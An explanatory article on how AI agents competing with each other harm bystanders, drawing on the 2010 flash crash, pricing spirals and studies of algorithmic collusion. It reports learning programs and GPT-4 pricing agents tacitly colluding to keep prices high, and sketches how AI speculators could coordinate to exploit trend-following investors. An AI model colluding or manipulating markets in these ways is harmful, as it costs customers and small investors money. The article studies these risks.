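# Norms for sparing third parties when AI agents contend with each other

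## Who counts as a bystander when AI agents contend?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf with little supervision, planning its own steps and dealing with websites, machines and other agents along the way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of such agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to military commanders, while simpler automated programs set prices and defend computer networks. These systems often work against one another because the people behind them have conflicting goals. Norms for sparing third parties are rules about what an agent may do to people outside the conflict while it tries to win. Some of these rules come from law and some from the ethics of competition, and developers can build others into the agents.

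Hammond and colleagues give an example, which they call very low-stakes, of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can pick one later and cancel the rest. Suppose two people in the same town do this for the same Saturday night. The two diners and their assistants are the contestants. A family that phones at six for a table and finds every restaurant full is a bystander. The restaurant owners are harder to classify. They take reservations knowing that some guests cancel, but no owner agreed to let two customers hold most of the tables in town and release nearly all of them at eight.

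### The terms

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. In a *contest*, two or more agents pursue goals that cannot all be achieved. The *participants* are those agents and their principals. A *bystander*, or third party, is a person who is not a participant and has not agreed to bear the contest's risks. When an action harms someone who had no say in it and is not compensated, economists call the harm an *externality*. *Restraint* means giving up some advantage in a contest to avoid or reduce harm to bystanders.

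A *norm* is a rule that guides people's decisions. Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*, points out that many norms are vague and that norms can conflict, so that a person can obey one only by breaking another. An agent that owes its principal an effort to win and owes strangers some restraint faces this conflict from the start.

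*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) defines a bystander more broadly, as anyone who acts in the same environment as an AI assistant but whom the assistant does not serve. This definition works for a lone assistant, but in a contest it would also include the rival, whom an agent may disadvantage within limits. A shop that loses a customer to a cheaper shop suffers a real loss, but it doesn't have the grounds for complaint that a stranger would have.

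### Four people who are hard to place

When two sellers use AI agents to compete on price, their customer is a bystander, even though she deals directly with at least one of them. She is a party to a sale, while the contest is between the sellers over who gets her money. She has accepted the posted price, but not whatever the pricing agents did to arrive at it. She gains if they undercut each other and pays more if they stop, but she is on neither side.

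A hijacked computer can take part in a contest while its owner remains a bystander. Suppose an attacker takes over the PC in a dentist's office and uses it, with thousands of others, to flood a target with traffic. To the defender, the PC is part of the contest, but the dentist pursues no goal against the target and probably knows nothing about it. She may have carelessly skipped some updates, but that does not make her a participant. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as standard, people have stringent rights against being killed or injured. One common justification for harming them anyway, called a lesser-evil justification, is that the harm is necessary for a sufficiently important good. That literature is about bodily harm, but the reasoning seems to carry over to smaller losses. It would let the defender block the PC's traffic, but not wipe the disk and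 the patients' records on it if blocking was enough.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's interface and degrades service for everyone else who uses it. If the agent's owner is watching a competitor's prices, the contest is between the two companies, and the other users are bystanders. They accepted some slowness when they agreed to share a server, but hardly this much. If those users are running their own agents that compete for the same capacity, they are participants in the contest for the server but still bystanders to the price competition that set it off. Bystander status is therefore relative to a particular contest.

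The saver whose fund trades in a crashing market has the weakest claim of the four to be a bystander. The fund trades for her benefit, so she is close to being a principal, and she accepted the risk that prices fall. It is less clear that she accepted the risk of a fall caused by trading programs reacting to one another. It is reasonable to treat her as a participant for ordinary losses and a bystander for losses from that kind of fall, though in practice nobody could divide a given loss neatly between the two.

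Outsiders usually have few ways to defend themselves. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the agent artifacts it examined, but rarely found that the people affected had notice, standing, or a way to challenge what the agent did. In the server example, the company that runs the interface can see the flood of queries but cannot tell whose account is behind it.

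### How the harm arrives

An agent can mistake a bystander for a target. For example, a defensive agent might see a burst of odd requests from a clinic's network and cut the clinic off, when the requests actually came from a new booking system. The agent intends the harm but is wrong about whom it is harming. The laws of war have a rule against this, called distinction, which permits attacks only on legitimate targets.

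Agents can also use bystanders. An attacker that hijacks a dentist's PC to help flood a target with traffic is using the PC as a tool. An attacker that hides its software inside a hospital's network is using the patients as a shield, because a defender will hesitate to strike there. A rough test for such cases is whether the plan would still work without the bystander. Neither of these would, since the flood depends on other people's computers and the hiding place depends on the risk to patients.

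Most harm to bystanders is probably more boring than that. The two diners' plans would work just as well if the family had stayed at home; the family loses its evening as a side effect. Yang and colleagues have worked out this kind of harm in some detail. They measure a person's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much her own actions determine what happens next. Formally it is the mutual information between her next *H* actions and the state of the world after them, given the state she starts in:

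$$E = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

*E* is zero if the bystander's actions don't affect where things end up. *J* is the sum of *E* over an episode, with later steps discounted. The assistant disempowers the bystander if her *J* is lower under its learned behaviour than it would be, in the same place and with the same people, under some reference behaviour, such as moving at random.

In the experiments, the assistant learns only to raise its user's empowerment, in small grid worlds where it can move boxes that block people's paths. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the condition. The assistant's objective has no term for the bystander, so none of this harm was deliberate. The rate varied widely with the objective even on identical layouts, and a more capable assistant was not always more harmful, so there seems to be room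 for better objectives. These are toy worlds with a single assistant and simulated people who never adapt, so the percentages should not be applied to a real office. Adding a rival agent would presumably make the harm worse, though, because an agent that stops to clear someone's path may put itself at a disadvantage.

Third parties can also be harmed when rival agents stop competing. Two sellers' agents that used to undercut each other may learn to keep prices up, so their customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems *collusion*, and they note that agents can learn it without any developer intending it. Teaching agents to get along, a popular remedy for conflict between them, may therefore make this harm more likely.

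### Why cooperation between agents is not enough

Suppose two agents sell the same goods to one customer, and each can set a low price or a high one. The payoffs below are invented.

| Prices | Agent A | Agent B | Customer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both low | 2 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| A low, B high | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| A high, B low | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Both high | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

An agent that looks only at its own payoff goes low. Against a high-priced rival that earns it 5 instead of 4, and against a low-priced rival 2 instead of 1. So both agents end up with 2 when they could both have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and from inside the pair it looks like a failure. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, which means an outcome where somebody could gain without anyone else losing. If only the two agents count, "both low" is conflict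 in this sense. If the customer counts too, it is not, because every other row costs her at least 5. (They are well aware of this, and treat markets separately as a place where cooperation is unwelcome.)

If training the agents to cooperate with each other works perfectly, they move from the top row of the table to the bottom one. Each agent gains 2, the customer loses 10, and the total falls from 14 to 8, the lowest in the table. The total falls because at the high price the customer goes without things that are worth more to her than they cost to supply. A transfer of money alone would have left the total unchanged.

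To protect the customer, the agents have to count her payoff when they choose. Suppose the two agents choose together and value each unit of her payoff at *w* units of their own. They then prefer "both low" to "both high" when 4 + 10*w* > 8, or *w* > 0.4. With these numbers, "both low" also beats the mixed rows when *w* is above 0.4. Training the agents to be considerate towards each other does not change *w*.

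It is easy to leave the customer out by accident. *Worse Together* (2026), which found that separate agents for separate users often do worse than a single coordinator, calls for research on training agents to consider "the welfare of other agents and their users". That would help users who get in one another's way, but taken literally it does nothing for someone without an agent involved. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, cautions in its impact statement that cooperation may be undesirable when the agents disregard everyone else's interests.

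Cooperation between agents can also help bystanders. If two agents are knocking out a shared server by fighting over it, a truce helps the server's other users. Whether a truce is good for bystanders depends on whether the fight was harming or benefiting them.

People in this kind of dilemma behave differently from the agents in the table. In *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2014), pairs of people played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating with the partner harmed a passive outsider. The harm significantly reduced cooperation. According to Zhurakhovska, a relatively small harm was enough, and the effect remained after controlling for what players expected their partners to do. The experimenters could rule out inequity aversion, reciprocity and a concern for efficiency as explanations, and only guilt aversion fitted the results. Human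 rivals therefore have some reluctance to harm outsiders, though price-fixing cases show that it is not very reliable. An agent that maximises only the participants' payoffs has no such reluctance. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models learn something like it from human writing.

### What changes when the rivals are machines

Speed matters because a bystander needs time to object or get out of the way. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when escalating interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute crash in the US stock market that cost roughly a trillion dollars. They also describe how an attacking and a defending cyber agent might each learn that aggression works and keep escalating against each other, with real-world consequences if no human intervenes.

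AI agents can repeat a mistake on a much larger scale than people can. A clerk who misreads an instruction may place a few bad orders before a colleague notices, while an agent with the same misreading could place thousands in that time. Developers can also copy a model easily, so the same one may be running in millions of agents, including on both sides of a contest.

Those copies tend to choose alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of a GPT model chose every day between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on the share of drivers using that road. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes, close to the ideal of 60. When one added sentence warned that many drivers would see the same message and switch, about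 96 per cent of the agents crowded on to one road and trips averaged 95 minutes, although any single agent on it could have saved 69 minutes by switching. All-human groups given the same warning stayed close to an even split. Two other model families shifted in the same direction as the GPT model without locking on to one road, and the GPT model itself did not fully lock on with reasoning enabled.

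Sharing an input can be enough to make a group of agents leave capacity unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents used a number to help them choose between two services. In two of the models, groups whose members all got the same number left more capacity unused than groups whose members got different numbers, even though both kinds of group picked each service at nearly the same overall rate.

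The harm from this herding can fall mostly on the agents themselves rather than on bystanders. Ezaki and colleagues also ran mixed groups, and in one with 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. But the people needed an empty road to move to. When agents take all of a resource, as the two diners' assistants do with the tables, outsiders have no alternative to switch to.

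## How do trading algorithms harm people outside the trade?

Automated traders in a financial market can use up a shared resource, the supply of people willing to buy. That supply nearly ran out in the United States during the "flash crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Share indexes fell more than 5 per cent in five minutes and regained almost all of that in the next 90 seconds, according to *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010), a speech by the then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. The programs were competing with one another, but many of the people who lost money were small investors who had not planned to trade that day.

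### From one sell order to a crash

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. Their account begins with an asset manager, which Daly's *The Telltale Trade* names as Waddell & Reed. The firm owned shares and wanted protection against a fall, so it set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and its sellers make money when the index drops.

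At 2:32 p.m. the firm started a program that kept selling at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the volume the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The same firm had earlier taken over five hours to sell that many, using human judgement and more careful programs.

The rule is weak because volume is a poor measure of demand. If the market trades 20,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 1,800. If other traders then start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, the program sells 3,600 a minute, even though nobody new wants to own any.

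The first buyers of the E-mini contracts included high-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within seconds and try to hold very little. They built up about 3,300 contracts and began selling them at 2:41. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. With few longer-term buyers, the high-frequency firms traded largely with each other, in what the regulators' staffs called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. By then, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

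At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers came back, and after the pause the price steadied and began to rise. The asset manager's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery.

The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares through traders who make money from gaps between the price of the E-mini and the prices of the shares in the index. They were buying the cheap futures and selling the shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programmed their systems to pull back or withdraw when an index moved abnormally. Each withdrawal was prudent for the firm, but together they left some shares with no serious buyers. The only offers left were "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent. Dealers posted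 these to meet a formal duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept them, but an automated order to sell at the best available price will do so.

As a result, Procter & Gamble's shares fell about 37 per cent, according to the SEC, and another stock that opened and closed above $40 traded at a penny in between. More than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors buy and sell like shares, temporarily lost over half their price. In all, 324 securities moved more than 60 per cent from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

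### Who lost

Most of the lost market value came back the same afternoon, so an investor who did nothing lost little from the crash itself. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, many of them because of an instruction they had left with a broker weeks or months before.

A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell a share once its price drops to a chosen level. Usually the broker then sells at whatever price is available. Suppose a retired teacher owns a $40 share and has set a stop at $36. The price touches $36 and triggers her order, but the buyers have left, so she sells at $20. Fifteen minutes later the share is back near $40.

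Schapiro estimates that more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders were triggered between 2:30 and 3:00. If each order sold at 10 per cent below the closing price, she calculates, those investors lost more than $200 million compared with waiting for the close. She calls the 10 per cent conservative but presents the calculation as a hypothetical illustration, so the result is a rough guide to scale rather than a measured loss.

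Cancelling trades helped only some of these people. The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from the 2:40 level, so a $40 share sold at $15 went back to its owner, but the teacher's sale at $20 would have stood. Schapiro told Marketplace (2011), a US radio programme, that many more investors had sold at unreasonably low prices without having their trades cancelled. The interviewer mentioned listeners whose stop-loss orders had left them with huge tax bills, presumably because the sales made years of paper gains taxable. Cancellation can also cause new losses. A trader who bought at $15 and quickly resold at $30 would lose the purchase but still owe the share to the second buyer.

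High-frequency firms did much better. Schapiro said they had a "very profitable day", according to ICI's *SEC Chairman*, a note from the fund industry's trade body. They accounted for half of the market's volume and were net sellers.

Like the saver whose fund trades in a crashing market, the teacher counts as a participant when she suffers ordinary losses, but she was arguably a bystander to this one. Her claim is weaker than the saver's in one respect, because she chose an order that sells at any price. She could have set a minimum price, at the risk of not selling at all in a genuine collapse. But a stop-loss order relies on the market price to show when to sell, and at $20 the price reflected only that the buyers' computers had switched off.

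### The dispute over causes

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) conclude from detailed records of E-mini trades that the high-frequency firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the unusual selling pressure. In the later published version, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compare 6 May with the three days before it and find that the firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

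These findings are consistent, because a firm that sells its holdings within seconds does little damage when buyers are plentiful, but the same habit added to the fall in prices on 6 May. This matters to anyone writing a rule for such programs, since a regulator who had watched them on ordinary days would probably have found nothing to object to.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange disputed the blame that the regulators' staffs had put on the asset manager, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and that the firm sold more than half of them while the price was rising. That is a fair point about size, but it does little to justify a rule that sold faster as the market became more frantic. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* puts more weight on the splitting of trade among many venues. How closely these venues are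 linked depends on traders who buy in one and sell in another, and on this view, prices became fragile when those traders stopped.

In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders expect heavy selling. At times on 6 May, his orders made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. The CFTC said that his orders had contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers that helped bring on the crash. But he probably made an already fragile market only somewhat more fragile, since he had switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and had spoofed on many other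 days without a crash.

Even if Sarao deserves more of the blame than that, a ban on deceptive trading would not have prevented the other actions that contributed to the crash, all of which were legal. The asset manager was hedging, the high-frequency firms were limiting their risk, and the dealers who withdrew were protecting themselves from prices they could not trust.

### Knight Capital

A program can go badly wrong without doing much harm to outsiders. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to install new order-handling software on one of the firm's eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and a signal meant for the new software switched it on. The function no longer had a working check on whether an order was complete, so it kept sending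 more orders. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight made about four million trades in 154 shares. It ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

Most people who traded with Knight got slightly favourable prices. Knight's shareholders bore the loss, and they had at least chosen to invest in a trading firm. Some outsiders also lost out, because Knight's orders helped move the prices of 75 of the stocks by more than 5 per cent, and anyone who bought one while its price was temporarily high overpaid. But there was nothing like the wave of sales by retail investors at a fraction of the proper price.

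Knight's software was, if anything, worse than the asset manager's, but the market around it was different. Other firms kept quoting, so Knight's mistaken orders were filled at real prices, and regulators had already abolished stub quotes. Knight was also buying some shares while selling others, which put less pressure on the market as a whole. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the shares, so Knight was left with most of its mistaken trades. Cancelling trades had protected outsiders in 2010, but cancelling all of Knight's mistaken trades in 2012 would have rescued the firm at the expense of whoever had traded with it in good faith.

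### Stopping the contest

Regulators and exchanges built most of today's safeguards between 2010 and 2013. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC's Schapiro* (2011) describes several early ones, including the ban on stub quotes, clearer rules for cancelling trades and a requirement that brokers check orders before they reach an exchange. The main automatic protections now work roughly as follows.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
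| --- | --- | --- |
| Price band | An order would trade too far from the share's average price over the last five minutes (5 per cent for most large companies) | The trade cannot happen; if the price stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day | Trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two levels and until the next day at the third |
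| Pre-trade limit | An order exceeds the firm's credit or size limits, or looks like an error | The broker's system rejects the order |
| Kill switch | Staff or a monitoring system notice a runaway program | The firm or exchange cancels its open orders and blocks new ones |

Price bands replaced an earlier rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes after a 10 per cent move. Schapiro noticed early on that, under that rule, a single freak trade could stop trading for everyone. A band blocks the freak trade and lets other trading continue.

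If the teacher's share has averaged $40 over the last five minutes, the band prevents anyone from trading it below $38, so she cannot end up selling at $20. But the band moves with the average. If the price settles at $38, the lower edge drops to $36.10 and then further, so a long enough fall will still trigger her stop. She then sells at about $36, as she had instructed.

All four safeguards protect outsiders by interrupting the contest, but none changes what traders are trying to achieve. An asset manager may still sell without regard to price, and a dealer may still leave the market when conditions look bad.

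An older arrangement did put duties on the traders themselves. Schapiro describes how the "specialists" who ran trading on the main exchanges had to provide liquidity (be ready to buy and sell) and keep prices from jumping around. They also had to refrain from trading that would make a price move worse, such as selling aggressively to the remaining buyers while the price was falling. In exchange, they had the best access to the market. Schapiro asked whether the fastest trading firms, which now have that access, should accept similar duties.

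Regulators have adopted only a small part of her suggestion. Registered market makers must now quote within a set distance of the best price, but no general rule stops a fast firm from selling heavily as prices fall. Firms could reasonably object to such a rule, because a firm that holds on to falling shares while its rivals sell will take the largest loss, and firms that aren't registered as market makers could escape the duty.

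### What the safeguards miss

Halting one market can damage another that depends on it. On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower and the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. An ETF normally trades close to the value of what it owns because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Traders could not do this safely with so many shares paused. Some ETFs fell by about a third while the shares they held fell much less, and stop-loss orders again sold small investors' holdings near the bottom.

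In some markets, nobody can halt trading. On 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9 per cent against the dollar within minutes in early Asian trading. Banks trade currencies directly with one another, so there was no central exchange that could halt trading. The Chicago exchange paused its sterling futures, but this may have made matters worse, because dealers used the futures price as a guide.

A trading halt can cause the panic it is meant to prevent, because traders who expect a market to shut have a reason to sell before it does. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its share markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed them on its first day and again three days later, after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator then suspended it.

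These safeguards also don't prevent harm from price moves within their limits. A trader can move a share's price by 3 or 4 per cent at somebody else's expense without reaching a 5 per cent limit.

### Traders that learn

Nobody had programmed a computer to profit from panic in 2010, but a program that learns from its results might learn to do so. The high-frequency firms' profits that day suggest that panics are sometimes profitable. *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (Milliken, 2024) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that neural networks could learn the value of amplifying an outside shock. Hall said that firms must avoid strategies that seek to profit this way. The committee has since said that AI programs might exploit weaknesses in other trading firms in a way that sets off large moves in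 share or bond prices, according to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*.

Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, finance professors at the Wharton School, have studied how AI speculators could profit at other investors' expense. In an earlier paper with Yan Ji, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, they simulated speculators that had private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how much to trade. Without communicating, the programs came to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would and earned higher profits as a result. Their newer research, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), shows how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy because a price has risen and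 sell because it has fallen.

An example with invented numbers shows why such manipulation can be profitable. Suppose a share is worth $100 and its price rises by $2 for every 10 shares bought, net of sales. Two speculators together buy 10 shares at an average of $101, which raises the price to $102. Trend-followers respond by buying 20 shares, 10 of them from the speculators. The price therefore rises by only another $2, to $104, and these trades happen at about $103. When the price returns to $100, the speculators have made $20 and the trend-followers have lost $60. The other $40 goes to the dealers who supplied the remaining shares.

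The speculators have to coordinate because each wants to sell before the other, and if either sells too early, the price rise that attracts the trend-followers never happens. The price never moves more than 4 per cent from its starting point, so a 5 per cent band would not interfere.

The teacher's stop-loss order is also a positive-feedback rule, since it sells because the price has fallen. Speculators could run the same scheme downwards by selling first, setting off the stops, and buying the shares back cheaply. In the flash crash she lost money as a side effect, and the professionals' plans would have worked without her. In this scheme the profit comes from her order, so she has a much stronger complaint. The Wharton research shows that such coordination is possible, but not that it happens in real markets.

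Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warns of a less deliberate problem in her June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She says that agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the original goals. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design cause such herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that, in an earlier letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

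Breeden raises two possible remedies. One is a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This extends the existing approach and would have the same blind spots. The other is to build public policy aims into the agents' own objectives, which would be a bigger change, closer to the old specialists' duties. This would be hard to do well, because an agent that counted only the harm from its own decision would usually find that leaving was harmless. In 2010, each dealer's withdrawal made little difference on its own, but together the withdrawals emptied the market. An agent's objective would therefore have to account for what similar agents were likely to do at the same moment.

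It is unclear how soon any of this will matter. In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Breeden cites a review of practitioners' views as evidence that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she adds that this could change quickly. By November 2026 Hall was more concerned, and warned in a speech called *Principals and Agents* that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month the Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning about volatility and liquidity, and extended it to payments and investment services (Business Quarter, *Bank warns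 over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Firms that keep autonomous AI away from trading avoid the dangers that come with learning, but they can still cause harm with simpler programs like the asset manager's in 2010, which followed one rule and did not learn.

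## How do rival pricing algorithms harm buyers?

On 18 April 2011 a bookseller on Amazon was asking $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping, for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on developmental biology. Two sellers were offering new copies, and each used a program that automatically set its price as a fixed multiple of the other's.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen worked out two sellers' pricing rules by watching the book's page after a colleague had tried to buy a copy. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't have the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin.

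Each day the two rules together multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. A starting price $p_0$ therefore becomes, after *n* days,

$$p_n = p_0 \times 1.2684^n$$

At that rate the price doubles about every three days, and a $135 book passes $23 million in 51 days. The growth has no limit because no prices above zero satisfy both rules at once. Each time profnath reprices, bordeebook's price is too low by its own rule, and correcting it makes profnath's too low. If the product of the multipliers had been less than 1, the price would have fallen towards zero instead. If either seller had kept its price fixed, the other would have changed its price once and stopped.

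The high prices harmed almost nobody, because used copies started at $35.54 and no human buyer would accidentally pay a million dollars for a textbook. The sellers probably lost a sale or two. Somebody evidently noticed on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The buyer most at risk would have been another program, such as a library's ordering system instructed to buy the cheapest new copy with no price limit, a weakness it would have shared with a stop-loss order that sells at any price.

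A spiral like this would matter if buyers could neither wait nor go elsewhere. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a town and two online sellers have the last generators that can arrive in time. If their programs follow the rules from the textbook case but update every ten minutes, the price of a $600 generator rises to about $2,500 within an hour. Some people will pay that, for instance to keep a relative's oxygen machine running.

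In the spiral, each program bases its price only on the other seller's price, so prices would climb just as fast with a full warehouse. Sellers can defend part of an emergency price rise when it reflects how scarce generators are, since a high price may draw in more from elsewhere and discourage people from buying two. That defence doesn't apply here. A maximum price in either program would stop the spiral.

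### How programs learn to keep prices high

A buyer is much less likely to notice that two shops have stopped undercutting each other, and that everything costs a little more than it should, than to notice a textbook priced at $23 million.

In the prisoner's dilemma between two sellers, undercutting always pays if they meet only once, but sellers who meet every day can react to each other. Suppose, with the same invented payoffs as before, that one seller undercuts today and its rival also goes low tomorrow. The first seller earns 5 + 2 = 7 over the two days, but it would have earned 4 + 4 = 8 by leaving its price alone, so one day of retaliation is enough to make the price cut a mistake. Retaliating costs the rival nothing extra, because going low is also its best reply to a low price.

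Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that programs can discover this by trial and error. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, an old and simple method. Each seller chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, and remembered only the two prices of the previous round. That gives 225 possible situations. For each one the program kept a score for each price, which estimated the total profit to expect from charging it. The programs began by pricing at random and gradually shifted to whichever price had the best score. After each round they updated one score:

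$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price charged, *π* the profit just earned and *s′* the situation that follows. The learning rate *α* controls how far one experience moves the score, and *δ*, set at 0.95, is the weight on the future. The last term makes the score of a price cut depend on what happens next. A cut brings a high *π* at once, but if the rival responds with low prices, the next situation has low scores, which lower the score of the cut. After enough repetitions, cutting the price has a lower score than holding it.

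Once the programs had settled down, they earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. To find out why neither program cut its price, Calvano and colleagues forced one to do so for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next round. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money overall more than 95 per cent of the time. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to the future, which is good evidence that retaliation, rather than a failure to learn, was keeping prices up. The programs' share of the cartel's extra profit fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

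The programs took at least about 400,000 rounds to settle, which is over a thousand years for a shop that changes its prices daily, although prices began to rise much earlier. The result also depends on the market and the algorithm. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the goods are identical and the cheapest seller takes every sale. Of the 21 pairings that left out an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended with prices close to cost, but two copies of UCB paired together kept prices near the maximum.

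### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, so researchers have a detailed record and pricing software can see every competitor's price. Software that learns from market data became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

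Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how it reacted to crude oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

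Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software when its local market was changing anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for encouragement from the brand's headquarters, which should depend less on local conditions. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) puts the resulting rise in margins at roughly 15 per cent.

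The differences between markets are more informative than the average. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from the software, although better demand prediction alone should have helped them too. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, reaching almost 40 per cent above those in markets where none had. In the markets where all had adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the retaliation in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, though honest competitors also match price cuts.

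An earlier draft by Assad put the average rise at 9 per cent, and at 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted, so the estimates are sensitive to the method. The researchers also can't tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same software, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

A 40 per cent rise in margins raises prices by a much smaller percentage. If a petrol station's margin is 10 cents a litre, the rise adds 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. A driver will hardly notice, and people rarely complain about losses this small, but 10,000 drivers who fill up weekly lose about €1 million a year in total.

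### Language models need no practice

Language models can reach prices above the competitive level without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit while setting prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them that the rival was a computer. They soon reached prices well above the competitive level. A prompt that repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices than one that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The newer GPT-5.2 also priced above the competitive level.

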